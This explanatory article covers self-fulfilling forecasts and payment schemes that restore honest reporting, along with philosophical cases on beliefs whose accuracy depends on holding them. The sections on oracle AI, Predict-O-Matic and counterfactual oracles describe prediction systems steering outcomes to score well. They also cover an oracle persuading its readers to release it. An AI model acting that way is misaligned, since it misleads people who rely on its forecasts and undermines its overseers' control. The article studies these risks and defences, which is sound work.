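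These errors correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from equal probabilities for all five outcomes (0.41) than with the strength of the forecaster's influence (0.31). Near equal probabilities, an honest forecast earns a low quadratic score, but the forecaster also gains little by making any one outcome more likely. Farther away, the forecaster has more to gain by using the forecast to influence the outcome.

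These averages show that the errors also occur outside specially built examples, but they aren't estimates of real forecasters' errors. In the random cases, the outcome probabilities depended only on the forecast and a randomly drawn table. Few economists or pollsters have that much influence over what they predict.

### Which fixed point pays best

An honest report at a fixed point p earns G(p). The graph of G bends upwards, so a forecaster that wants the highest score prefers fixed points near the ends of the range. Under the quadratic score, it prefers the fixed point furthest from 0.5. In the bank example, reports of 0.1 and 0.9 both earn 0.91, while 0.6 earns 0.76. A newspaper AI that could give only honest reports would therefore be indifferent between a bank that is probably safe and one that will probably fail.

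If the AI may report any probability, it scores highest by reporting 1. That report gives the bank a 94.6% chance of a run and earns 0.946 on average, while reporting 0 gives it an 8.1% chance and earns 0.919. The AI therefore announces that a run is certain and makes one very likely, even though Omega pays it only for accuracy.

A different strictly proper rule can reverse this preference. Suppose Omega keeps the quadratic score but takes back a dollar if the run happens. For an event the forecast can't influence, the fine doesn't change the best report, since the forecaster would pay it equally often whatever it reported. In the bank example, the best report falls to about 0.02, with an 8% chance of a run. A fine for the run not happening would favour causing it. So two rules that elicit beliefs about rain equally well can give a forecaster opposite goals for the bank.

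An accurate record doesn't reveal this kind of influence. Suppose the AI reported 0.9 for many similar banks and runs followed at nine in ten of them. A statistician who checked its forecasts would find nothing wrong, though most of those banks would have survived if it had reported 0.1. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, observe that true predictions are hard to fault but defend the common suspicion of predictions that make themselves true. They argue that automated prediction makes the problems with such predictions worse.

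The question matters to AI researchers because some have proposed *oracle AI*, a system that only answers questions, as a safer design than one that acts in the world. The blog post argues that an oracle rewarded for accuracy would still try to shape the world, and that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which humans are dead or under an AI's control. A quarter-point of influence on an election is far from that outcome. The post concedes that a single yes-or-no forecast may not change much, but adds that influence could build up over many forecasts. The mathematics does establish that a system can have a preference about the outcome even if its designers rewarded only its predictions.

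### Using the influence or taking the odds as given

The pollster that reports 0.8 uses its influence to improve its score. It works out the probability that would follow from each report and picks the report with the highest expected score. Perdomo and colleagues call such a choice *performatively optimal*.

A forecaster could instead take the probability as given and look for the report that scores best against it. If it considers reporting 0.8, it finds that the probability would be 0.725, so it prefers to report 0.725. But reporting 0.725 would make the probability 0.706, and reporting 0.706 would make it 0.702. The forecaster settles at 0.7, the only report it has no reason to revise. Such a report is *performatively stable*, and under a strictly proper rule the stable reports are exactly the fixed points.

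In the bank example, a forecaster that revises in this way ends at 0.1 if it starts from 0.5, and at 0.9 if it starts from 0.7. It ends up honest in both cases, but whether the bank survives depends on an arbitrary starting point. Oesterheld and colleagues still think this is probably safer than the lever, because the forecaster isn't choosing among fixed points to serve a goal. Its users could also ask it only questions that have a single, harmless fixed point.

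The two ways of choosing a report resemble EDT and CDT, and the resemblance holds in the following game. Omega predicts the agent's report and fills an urn with 1,000 balls, making a fraction f(r) of them red, where r is the predicted report and f is the pollster's function. The agent then reports the probability of drawing a red ball and receives the quadratic score. Suppose Omega never errs. An agent that follows EDT reports 0.8, expects 725 red balls and earns 79.5 cents on average. An agent that follows CDT treats the contents of the urn as fixed, so 0.7 is the only report it can give without wanting to change it. The urn then holds 700 red balls, and the agent earns 79 cents on average. FDT agrees with EDT if Omega predicts the report by running the agent's decision procedure.

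The pollster's report, by contrast, causes supporters to vote, so a follower of CDT would also report 0.8. To get the honest answer from CDT, Oesterheld and colleagues have to assume that the forecaster doesn't think its report causally affects the probability.

How an AI learns can also determine which kind of forecaster it becomes. Suppose a program reports 0.8, observes whether the event happens, and moves its report slightly in the direction that would have improved its score for that outcome. When the report is 0.8, the event happens 72.5% of the time, so on average the program lowers its report, and it continues until it reaches 0.7. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, analyse training of this type, which ignores the report's effect on the outcome when calculating each adjustment. If a program with the same event and scoring rule instead tries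 many reports and records the average score of each, it will find that 0.8 has the highest average.

Developers may unintentionally bring back the use of influence. If they test many learning programs of the first type and keep the one with the highest total score, they favour any program that has found a way to use its influence.

### Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, published on LessWrong in October 2019, made the worry about self-fulfilling forecasts familiar to people who work on AI safety. The machine in the story learns to answer questions about the future. Its training rewards accurate predictions, and nobody tells it to influence anything, but people who hear its answers act on them.

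People soon disagreed about whether such a machine would start to fulfil its own prophecies. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that by default it wouldn't. Its model of the world might contain a device called Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but it needn't recognise that device as itself. It also can't take its own answer into account while still working that answer out. John_Maxwell suggested that doing so would require time travel.

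Demski replied in a comment that the machine could become fairly good at guessing what it was about to say, and that self-fulfilling forecasts could arise even without that ability. He imagined someone who often asks the machine what they will do and tends to do whatever it says, if they can see how. The first answers make this person's behaviour slightly more regular. The machine learns the new pattern, especially the predictions that worked best as suggestions, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. The person and the machine together reach a fixed point without anyone looking for one.

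Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, added that training would favour the same result. If the machine learns from outcomes that its own predictions affected, training will keep whichever version makes predictions that come true, and finding fixed points is a good way to make them. He agreed with John_Maxwell that the problem probably wouldn't arise if the machine learned only from events it couldn't have affected and stopped learning before anyone used it. This seems the most useful point in the exchange, because engineers can check what data a system learned from more easily than whether it recognises itself. John_Maxwell later accepted part of the worry. A follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, suggests that a predictor with no special view of itself could still produce self-fulfilling prophecies if it believed that very reliable predictors exist.

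Demski also lists upsetting expectations that already fulfil themselves as a way the machine might go wrong. Money, for example, has value largely because everyone expects it to keep its value. If a trusted machine forecast a collapse, the forecast could come true because people then expected one, even if the machine had never compared the two futures and had no preference for either.

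## Payment schemes that restore accurate forecasts

The pollster whose confident forecasts bring out voters earns most by reporting 0.8, although 0.7 is the only report that matches the probability it produces. No strictly proper scoring rule removes this incentive to misreport for every event, but the person paying can make it small by choosing the rule carefully. The alternative is to change how the forecaster learns, who reads the forecast, or what the question is.

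### Rules with very uneven stakes

When the best report is neither 0 nor 1, it differs from the true probability by f′(r) × G′(r)/G″(r). The payer can choose G, the expected payment for an honest report, but can't change f, which describes the forecaster's influence. If G(r) = eᵏʳ, the ratio G′/G″ is 1/k at every report, so a large k makes the error small. The pollster's f has a slope of 0.25, so when k is 25, the pollster's best report is about 0.713. The candidate's chance of winning is then about 0.703, which reduces the error from 7.5 percentage points to one.

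Oesterheld and colleagues prove that exponential rules can make the error as small as desired for a yes-or-no event, provided the payer knows how steep f can be. Under such a rule, the expected loss from a misreport of a given size is proportional to eᵏᵖ, where p is the true probability, so the stakes rise steeply with p. With k at 25, the same misreport loses about 65 times as much at 2/3 as at 1/2, and nearly half a billion times as much at 0.9 as at 0.1. If it loses a cent at 0.1, it loses over $4.8 million at 0.9. Nobody could pay a human forecaster on that scale, and an AI trained with such a rule might be much worse at judging probabilities near 1/2 than near 2/3. A payer who accepts an error of three percentage points needs a k of only about 8, which makes the stakes at 0.9 about 800 times those at 0.1.

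Oesterheld and colleagues show that under any payment rule that guarantees a small error, the stakes must vary by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They must vary this much even within the range of probabilities from 1/4 to 3/4.

With three or more outcomes, even impractical rules cannot guarantee accurate forecasts. When a forecaster has little influence, the smallest error that any proper rule can guarantee shrinks no faster than the influence does. The quadratic score matches this rate up to a constant factor, so tuning the rule would gain little.

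Any exponential rule also favours some fixed points over others. For the bank that might suffer a run, where 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points, the rule with k at 25 makes the forecaster report about 0.94, and a run is then about 92% likely. Using e⁻ᵏʳ instead would favour the lowest fixed point. A payer who knows whether a high or low probability is better can therefore choose the rule to match.

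### Paying for accuracy alone

The pollster is tempted to misreport only because the quadratic score penalizes uncertainty, q(1 − q), as well as inaccuracy, (r − q)². Here r is the reported probability and q is the event's probability after the report. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes penalizing only inaccuracy.

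The difficulty is that the payer sees whether the event happened but never sees q. Two events are enough to get round this if they have the same probability and happen independently. Code each outcome as 1 or 0, call the outcomes y₁ and y₂, and charge the forecaster

(y₁ − r)(y₂ − r).

Each factor averages q − r, so the charge averages (q − r)², which is zero only if the report is accurate. A forecaster who reports 0.7 pays 9 cents if both events happen and 49 cents if neither does, but receives 21 cents if only one happens. These amounts average zero when the true probability is 0.7.

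The formula in Boeken and colleagues' paper works for two or more events. A small sample makes the payment more variable but doesn't change which report is best. The scheme also treats all fixed points equally, since reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 about the bank each have an expected charge of zero. This is consistent with the theorem that every scoring rule fails for some event, because that theorem concerns ordinary rules, which score each report against a single outcome.

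A hospital that gives the same risk score to many similar patients could pay for forecasts in this way, but the method doesn't suit an election, which happens only once. The two events must also be independent. If a shared cause makes them tend to happen together, the average charge rises by their covariance, and the forecaster can again gain by influencing them.

### Forecasters that take the probability as given

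A payer who trains the forecaster, as AI developers do, can keep the quadratic score and change how the forecaster responds to it. As the report r rises, the expected score changes at the rate

G″(r)(f(r) − r) + f′(r)G′(r).

The first term rewards moving the report towards the true probability, and the second rewards moving the probability itself. A *stop-gradient* is an instruction in training software to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating a rate like this one. Applying it to f(r) deletes the second term. The first term is zero only where f(r) = r, so the program stops adjusting only at a fixed point. The program that learned from one outcome at a time and settled at 0.7 did not need a stop-gradient, because each outcome was already in the data when it calculated its adjustment.

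Perdomo and colleagues studied a cruder method, repeated retraining, in which the developer publishes a forecast, fits the next one to the outcomes that followed, and repeats the process. If the slope of f stays between −c and c for some constant c below 1, the forecasts converge to the only fixed point.

For the bank, the starting forecast again determines whether the process ends at 0.1 or 0.9. The dividing line is the third fixed point, 0.6. The slope of f there is about 1.2, so the process magnifies small departures from that point. A developer who wanted the bank to survive could start from a low forecast, but to do this reliably they would need to know roughly where the dividing line is.

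Whether retraining settles on an accurate forecast also depends on the size of each step. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam is 0.5 when the forecast is 0.5, and falls by 1.2 points for every point added to the forecast. A forecaster that starts at 0.6 and moves all the way to the observed frequency each time goes to 0.38, then 0.644, and keeps swinging more widely. One that moves only a little towards the observed frequency each time settles at 0.5.

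Oesterheld and colleagues find the same tendency in prediction markets. If each trader has only a small weight, the price ends up close to a fixed point. They also warn that good incentives during training don't guarantee what a program will pursue on new questions.

### A flat fee and an audit

Human forecasters come already trained, but one can sometimes check what they believed. A court could demand the internal documents of a bank that has misreported an economic figure. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds such audits to the model. The event has a probability p before the forecast, and the forecaster reports r. In one version, which Chan calls *drift*, the probability moves towards the report and becomes

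αr + (1 − α)p,

where α measures the forecaster's influence. The pollster is an example, with α = 0.25 and p = 0.7. An audit then exposes the misreport with a probability that grows with the gap between r and p, and a forecaster who fails it pays a fine.

Suppose the chance of exposure is (r − p)² and the fine is $4.50. Under the quadratic score, the pollster's best report drops from 0.8 to 0.71. A larger fine brings it closer to 0.7, but no finite fine makes it reach 0.7. The expected fine and the loss from inaccuracy are both proportional to the square of the exaggeration, so a small enough exaggeration is still profitable. Chan proves that this happens under every strictly proper rule when p is not 0, 0.5 or 1.

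Chan's solution is to pay the pollster a fixed fee instead of paying for accuracy. Only the fine then depends on the report, so the best report is exactly p. A constant payment isn't strictly proper, so the incentive to report p comes entirely from the audit.

Under drift, p is also the fixed point, but it generally isn't under *reversion*, Chan's other version, where confident forecasts make the outcome less certain, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home. If the candidate starts with a 90% chance and the pollster reports 0.9, the chance falls to 64.4%. The only report that would match the resulting chance is about 0.78, and the audit would penalize a pollster for giving it. So the scheme recovers what the forecaster believed before reporting, which may be a poor guide to the outcome once the forecast is public.

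The bigger problem is that the audit depends on p, and an auditor who could work out p independently would hardly need the forecaster. The scheme makes more sense when the auditor can find evidence of what the forecaster believed, such as emails or working papers. Chan doubts that it extends easily to AI systems, since it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

A forecast that nobody reads can't influence voters. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use this fact in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* to design a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only when its answer stays hidden.

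Suppose the pollster writes down a forecast. With a probability of 1 in 100, a machine locks it away, and after the election the machine pays the quadratic score. Otherwise the forecast appears in the newspapers and the pollster gets nothing. If the candidate has a 60% chance of winning when no forecast appears, the expected payment in dollars is

0.01 × [0.76 − (r − 0.6)²].

The pollster's expected payment no longer depends on the function f, which describes what happens when people read the forecast, because the pollster earns nothing in that case. It does best by reporting 0.6, and it has no financial interest in who wins.

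But 99 times out of 100, people read the forecast. With the f used so far, a published forecast of 0.6 raises the candidate's chance to 67.5%. Readers who believe the number are wrong by 7.5 points, the same error as if the pollster had used its influence and reported 0.8. The scheme removes the motive for manipulation but doesn't make the published number more accurate.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies, letting it learn only from predictions that were kept hidden. When a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. A published prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden predictions but not on the published ones.

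They accept this loss because they worry about a much more capable system. They assume that some possible answer would persuade its readers to release the oracle, and that the oracle would like to be released. If the oracle is switched off with no reward before anyone reads its answer, the persuasive answer earns it nothing.

An oracle paid only for unread answers forecasts what would happen if nobody read them, which is often useful in a warning. In the Nineveh example, where every forecast is wrong once people hear it, such an oracle would report a 90% chance of destruction, the people would repent, and the city would probably survive. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about asking an oracle to identify future risks. It also describes a variant in which answers go unread only inside the model that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away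 real answers.

The original design has some awkward requirements:

- The machine must be able to check the answer without help. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody still has to test the treatment when the answer is hidden.
- Nobody may respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle would then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.
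- Other oracles can cause the same trouble by accident. If two firms run similar oracles and hide answers at different times, each learns from events that the other's forecasts have influenced.

According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, the safety of a counterfactual oracle depends partly on such interactions and on the exact hypothetical situation the oracle considers.

### Forecasting each possible response

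A forecaster can also say what would happen under each response that people might make. Climate scientists do this when they predict temperatures for several levels of pollution. Let Y be the outcome and A the response. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of Y for each value of A. Boeken and colleagues call the target *forecast-invariant* if the forecast makes no further difference once A is settled:

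P(Y | A, forecast) = P(Y | A).

In one example, a government will impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large Covid outbreak is above 1/2, and the outbreak will happen exactly when there is no distancing. Any single probability the forecaster reports will be wrong, but a conditional forecast that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it is correct whatever the government does.

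Boeken and colleagues prove that when one knows only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if A blocks every connection between forecast and outcome. The Covid forecast would lose this guarantee if a frightening number also kept people at home without a government order. Boeken and colleagues admit that the assumption that A blocks every connection may be hard to justify in practice.

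A correct forecast can exist without anyone having a reason to report it. Suppose a manager will choose whichever of two projects has the better forecast. The first would succeed with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. The forecaster receives the quadratic score for the chosen project only, because nobody finds out how the other would have gone. If she reports both probabilities correctly, the manager chooses the first project and she expects to earn 75 cents. If she gives the first a 20% chance and reports the second correctly, the manager chooses the second and she expects to earn about 81 cents. She earns more by lying because the second project's outcome is easier to predict and her false forecast for the first is never tested.

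She might even have to misreport the project the manager does choose. A manager might choose the easily predicted project only after hearing one particular wrong number about it. If that number isn't too far off, the forecaster will report it. Boeken and colleagues use cases like this to prove that no ordinary scoring rule of practical interest rewards correct conditional forecasts for every way A might respond, even when the target is forecast-invariant.

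A payer who knows how A responds can solve this problem. Suppose the manager always picks the project with the better forecast and pays the forecaster a dollar if it succeeds. The forecaster then wants the manager to choose well, but she can exaggerate freely as long as the better project stays ahead. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small quadratic score, scaled to less than the difference between the projects' expected results. Here that difference is 0.25, so the manager could add one fifth of the score. The forecaster then earns 65 cents if she is honest and about 41 if she tells the earlier lie. The manager gets an accurate forecast for the chosen project and makes the right choice, but the forecast for the rejected project need only be low enough that the manager doesn't pick it. The manager also has to know a lower bound on the difference beforehand.

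### Random choices and rival forecasters

A manager who wants accurate forecasts for both projects has to leave each some chance of going ahead. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, considers markets in which experts forecast the results of each possible decision. In one example, the market forecast is a 60% chance that developer A will finish a job on time and an 80% chance that developer B will. An expert thinks the right numbers are 70% and 80%. She can profit only by correcting the forecast for A, so she wants the company to hire A, and can get it to do so by pretending that B is incompetent.

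Their solution is to choose at random, with every option having a positive probability, and to divide the expert's score by the probability of the option taken. If option a has probability dₐ and its forecast has an expected score of sₐ, the expert expects

Σ dₐ × (sₐ/dₐ) = Σ sₐ.

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them. If the manager with two projects takes the favourite with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, correct reports earn about $1.56 on average, and lying about the first project earns about $1.47. Chen and colleagues prove that the randomness is unavoidable, since a payment can't distinguish between two beliefs about an option the manager will never take.

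Taking the worse project one time in ten lowers the manager's average chance of success from 50% to 47.5%. Making that choice rarer raises the most the manager may owe for a single forecast, from $10 at 10% to $100 at 1%, with no limit as the probability approaches zero. With a fixed budget, the manager does best by giving the unattractive options just enough probability to keep the largest payment affordable and giving the rest to the favourite. Chen and colleagues also doubt that anyone would believe a promise to choose at random, because a manager who has just learned which developer is better will want to hire that one. Their guarantee covers one forecast at a time, so an expert who forecasts repeatedly might still mislead other experts and profit later from their mistakes.

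Other proposals avoid the random choice. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) scores forecasts against a substitute for the future outcome, which works only if the payer has a good substitute. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead makes two or more forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one's gain equals the others' loss. For example, each of two forecasters could receive her own quadratic score minus her rival's. If both know the true chances and one tricks the manager into choosing the more predictable project, both scores rise equally and she gains nothing. The manager can then always take the best option. The paper proves that only zero-sum competition makes this possible. In its small experiments, models trained this way didn't learn to influence outcomes even where the environment encouraged it.

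### What the payer must know or control

| Scheme | What the best report matches | What the payer must know or control |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential scoring rule | Nearly a fixed point, for yes-or-no events | A limit on the forecaster's influence, and money for very uneven stakes |
| Charge for inaccuracy alone | Any fixed point | Several independent outcomes for the same forecast |
| Stop-gradient training | A fixed point that depends on the starting forecast | How the forecaster learns |
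| Flat fee with audits | The probability before the forecast | Evidence of what the forecaster believed |
| Payment for unread forecasts | The probability if nobody reads the forecast | Who sees the forecast, and an automatic check |
| Share of the result plus a small score | The probability under the chosen option | How the decision depends on the forecast, and a minimum difference between options |
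| Random choice among options | The probability under every option | The decision, including a willingness to choose badly |
| Zero-sum competition | The probability under every option | The decision, and at least two forecasters |

None of these schemes requires the payer to know f exactly. A scheme that did would be unnecessary, because a payer who knew f could find the fixed points without asking anyone.

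A company choosing between developers has several workable schemes, because the forecast affects the result only through the company's own decision. A newspaper paying a human pollster has few options because the election happens once, the newspaper didn't train the pollster, and it can't pick the turnout at random. It could accept a small error under a moderately uneven rule, investigate what the pollster really believed, or leave some forecasts unpublished. Readers wouldn't see the unpublished forecasts, though, and the newspaper wanted the forecasts for them.

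## Beliefs whose accuracy depends on holding them

A pollster who publishes a forecast of 0.8 can privately and correctly think that the candidate's chance is 0.725. If the event responded to the pollster's credence instead, a pollster with a credence of 0.8 would have to know that 0.725 was right and still not believe it. Events sometimes respond to credences. Confidence can steady an athlete, and an interviewer may notice a job applicant's doubts however well the applicant hides them. In such cases a person can become more accurate by changing a belief, without learning anything new or being paid to change it.

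This is awkward for *accuracy-first epistemology*, the view that accuracy is the basic good that beliefs can have. Konek and Levinstein's *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* describes the view as borrowing its methods from practical decision theory, with a set of credences as the option and their accuracy as the payoff. This approach is called *epistemic decision theory*. The usual measure of inaccuracy is the squared error, summed or averaged over the propositions in question. Early arguments in the theory assumed that the facts don't depend on the credences, just as believing it will rain doesn't affect whether it does. In the 2013 paper *Epistemic Decision Theory*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves dropped that assumption and tried several versions of the theory on five cases.

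### Greaves's five cases

In *Promotion*, Alice's insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence, and Alice is no good at pretending. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. Her expected squared error is

(1 − x)(1 − x)² + x · x²,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 0.25. That is also the only fixed point.

*Arrogance* has the same numbers, but here the credence is evidence about the fact without causing it. Dave wonders whether he is arrogant, and he thinks arrogant people seldom suspect it of themselves. If he learned that his credence in his own arrogance was x, he would take the probability that he is arrogant to be 1 − x. Again, 1/2 is the only credence he wouldn't want to revise once he noticed it.

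In *Leap*, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps. If his credence in success is x, his chance of success is also x, so every credence is a fixed point. The expected squared error is x(1 − x), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when x is 0.5. At that peak, Bob's credence matches his chance of success exactly but will differ from the outcome by 0.5 whether he succeeds or fails. Greaves had conflicting intuitions about this case.

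In *Embezzlement*, Greaves's version of Newcomb's problem, Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has embezzled money. The colleague, who predicts her beliefs very reliably, has already predicted her credence in his guilt. If he predicted a credence of x, there is a chance of x that he scrambled some files that Charlie has since read. Each statement in the files is as likely to be false as true if he scrambled them, and every statement is true if he didn't. Denying his guilt would therefore be evidence that the files are intact, and accepting it would be evidence that they were scrambled.

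In *Imps*, the agent's credence affects the outcome causally rather than through a prediction. Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps, and a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 − x/2 chance of coming out to play. If she is certain that the child is there, each has an even chance of coming out. If she becomes certain that no child is there, all ten will come out.

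Suppose Emily sets her credence about each of the ten equal to that child's chance. If she believes what she sees, she is exactly right about the child on the grass and off by 1/2 about each of the others, for a total squared error of 10 × 1/4 = 2.5. If she is certain that there is no child on the grass, her total is only 1, because she is completely wrong about that child but exactly right about the other ten. Greaves calls this gain in total accuracy from denying the evidence an *epistemic bribe*.

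With n children in the summerhouse, the expected total is

(1 − x)² + n(x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + (n/4 − 1) · x(2 − x).

The factor x(2 − x) rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x does. So with fewer than four children in the summerhouse, Emily scores best by fully believing her eyes, and with exactly four, every credence scores the same. With more than four, her score improves as she believes her eyes less, and it is best when she disbelieves them completely. The same formula gives Charlie's expected error, conditional on her credence in her colleague's guilt, when the files contain n statements.

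### Evidential, causal and deliberational versions

Greaves considered epistemic versions of the standard decision theories. The evidential version selects the credences with the lowest expected error, calculated with the probabilities the person would have after learning that she had adopted those credences. It gives a credence of 1/2 in both Promotion and Arrogance and an extreme credence in Leap. It also implies that Charlie should deny her colleague's guilt if the files contain more than four statements, for the same reason that EDT implies one should take one box. Hardly anyone would call that a rational response to conclusive evidence.

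The causal version uses the probabilities that adopting the credences would bring about. It agrees about Promotion and Leap, where the credence influences the outcome. In Embezzlement it gives the verdict most people want, because the files are already scrambled or intact and denying the guilt would only add an error.

It has trouble with Arrogance. Suppose Dave starts with a credence of 0.2 that he is arrogant. His credence can't change whether he is, so his expected squared error from adopting x is

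0.2(1 − x)² + 0.8x²,

which is lowest at 0.2. The causal version therefore tells him to stay where he is. But a credence of 0.2 is evidence that he probably *is* arrogant, with probability 0.8. If he moves to 0.8, he gets evidence that 0.2 was right after all.

Greaves compared this with the *Psychopath Button*, a problem for ordinary causal decision theory (CDT) published by the philosopher Andy Egan in 2007. Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live among them than die. He thinks he is probably not a psychopath, but is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose killing the psychopaths and surviving is worth 10 to him, dying is worth −90, and he starts with a 5% credence that he is a psychopath. Pressing then has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, so under CDT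 he should press. Once he has decided to press, his credence that he is a psychopath jumps to, say, 95%, and the expected value of pressing falls to −85.

The usual fix is to let Paul's credences change while he deliberates, as those of Schwarz's buyer did when he hesitated between the seller's two boxes. With these numbers, Paul stops leaning either way when his confidence that he is a psychopath reaches 10%, because pressing and not pressing are then equally good.

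In Greaves's *deliberational* version of epistemic decision theory, Dave's deliberation can settle only on a credence of 1/2. Charlie stays certain of the guilt, concludes that her colleague foresaw this, and gives each statement in the files a credence of 1/2. The table covers cases with more than four statements in the files and more than four children in the summerhouse.

| Case | Evidential version | Causal version | Deliberational version |
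|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Arrogance | 1/2 | Dave's starting credence | 1/2 |
| Leap | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Embezzlement | Deny the guilt | Accept the guilt | Accept the guilt |
| Imps | Deny the child | Deny the child | Deny the child |

The deliberational version does well in every row but the last. Deliberation helped Dave and Charlie because their credences were evidence about facts that the credences didn't cause. Emily's credence does cause the other children to come out, and she knows exactly how, so she can't learn anything more about the facts by watching herself decide. Any theory that counts a belief's effects in its favour has to count the ten correct beliefs she would gain. Greaves concluded that judging beliefs by their consequences for accuracy doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by epistemic rationality.

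A cruder version would weigh the possibilities by Emily's present credences and ignore whether they depend on what she comes to believe. Greaves objected that its advice changes with how one divides up the possibilities. Konek and Levinstein answer that accuracy concerns a person's whole set of credences, so the right division is the finest one the person can make. Their own theory is close to the cruder version, but they give a reason for ignoring whether the possibilities depend on her beliefs.

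### Judging the state instead of the act

Konek and Levinstein take that reason from a story by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. An act is good when it brings the world into line with what the person wants, and a belief is good when it fits the world. On this account, even if God's belief that there is light causes there to be light, the belief is valuable because it is true, not because it produced the light.

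Konek and Levinstein therefore separate two questions about Emily. The first is whether *adopting* a certain credence would make her more accurate. It would, and someone who cared only about accuracy should take the bribe if she could. They regard this as a practical question. Building a particle collider would also lead to more accurate beliefs, and reading your sister's diary might too, but it isn't epistemically irrational to do neither. The second question, which they think matters for epistemic rationality, is whether the *state* a person is in fits the world as well as any other state would, by her own best estimate. A person is irrational if she prefers another state to her own, or if she ought to given her evidence.

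Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. All eleven children are now outside, and her evidence establishes this. Certainty that all eleven are outside fits the facts better than her own beliefs do, so she is irrational. If she tried to adopt that certainty, the ten children would go back to an even chance of coming out and her accuracy would fall. This fall doesn't affect the result, because the test compares how well belief states fit the world as it is, not as it would be if she adopted them. If Emily instead believes what she sees and assigns probability 1/2 to each of the other children being outside, no other state looks more accurate to her, and she passes.

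In Promotion, only a credence of 1/2 passes Konek and Levinstein's test. In Leap, every credence passes because each one matches the chance it creates, so here they disagree with all three theories in the table. They don't discuss Arrogance or Embezzlement, but their test should give the intuitive answers in those cases too. In Arrogance, Dave knows his own credence and must allow for what it reveals, which leaves him at 1/2. In Embezzlement, no state fits better than Charlie being certain about the guilt and having a credence of 1/2 for each file.

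This argument doesn't explain why the Emily who took the bribe ought to prefer a different state. She is certain that the grass is empty, so by her own credences she has no errors. Konek and Levinstein add a principle that a person who knows the objective chances must use them to estimate accuracy, even where her credences have come to differ from them. They admit that the principle isn't fully general, because it would give the wrong answer if imps rewarded false credences about the chances themselves. A simpler appeal to Emily's evidence would support the same conclusion, but then the evidence, not accuracy, would explain why she shouldn't take the bribe.

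The test also gives a person little guidance before she has any credence. Konek and Levinstein accept this. On their view, she can use epistemic rationality to tell when she has ended up in a bad state, but it guides her only indirectly, by ruling out whatever would lead to such a state.

### Counting all the propositions

One might instead deny that the bribe makes Emily more accurate. Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, object that Greaves scored eleven beliefs and left out everything that follows from them. One omitted statement is that the child on the grass is out if and only if the first child from the summerhouse is. Emily previously gave this 1/2, but if she takes the bribe, she becomes certain that it is false, when it is true. She becomes more accurate about other omitted statements, such as that the first two summerhouse children both come out, so one has to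 count them all.

Eleven yes-or-no facts give 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible worlds, and every set of worlds is a proposition. If Emily takes the bribe, she puts all her credence on one world, in which the grass is empty and all ten other children are out, but this isn't the actual world. Half of all propositions have the same truth value in both worlds, so she is completely right about those and completely wrong about the rest, and her average squared error is 0.5. If she instead believes what she sees, she spreads her credence evenly over the 1,024 worlds with a child on the grass, and her average squared error is about 0.25. Joyce and Weatherson prove that no coherent set of credences can have an average squared error above 0.5, and that taking the full bribe also lowers accuracy on many other measures.

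Scoring only a convenient few propositions can mislead, though scoring all 2²⁰⁴⁸ may seem like a trick because nobody has opinions about that many. In another of their examples, Ankita expects one storm this week, with a 75% chance of it coming on Wednesday and 25% on Thursday. Bojan expects no rain on any day. The storm comes on Thursday. If we score only the forecasts for each day, Ankita's total error is 1.125 and Bojan's is 1, even though only she foresaw the storm.

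Their result concerns someone who goes from being confident of a truth to being *certain* of a false world, and they are careful not to claim more. Greaves's imps, however, respond to every credence between 0 and 1. Suppose Emily gives the child on the grass a credence of x, sets her credence in each of the others at its chance h = 1 − x/2, and treats the children as independent. Averaged over all the propositions, her expected error is

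¼ × [1 + (2x² − 4x + 1)(h² + (1 − h)²)¹⁰].

The wider score, where lower is better, is 0.2498 if she believes her eyes and 0.5 if she takes the full bribe, as Joyce and Weatherson found. But it is 0.2485 at x = 0.4, which is about the best among credences of this form. The gain is tiny, but a credence of 0.4 in a child standing in plain view is still absurd. The wider score therefore blocks the bribe that Greaves described, but not a partial one.

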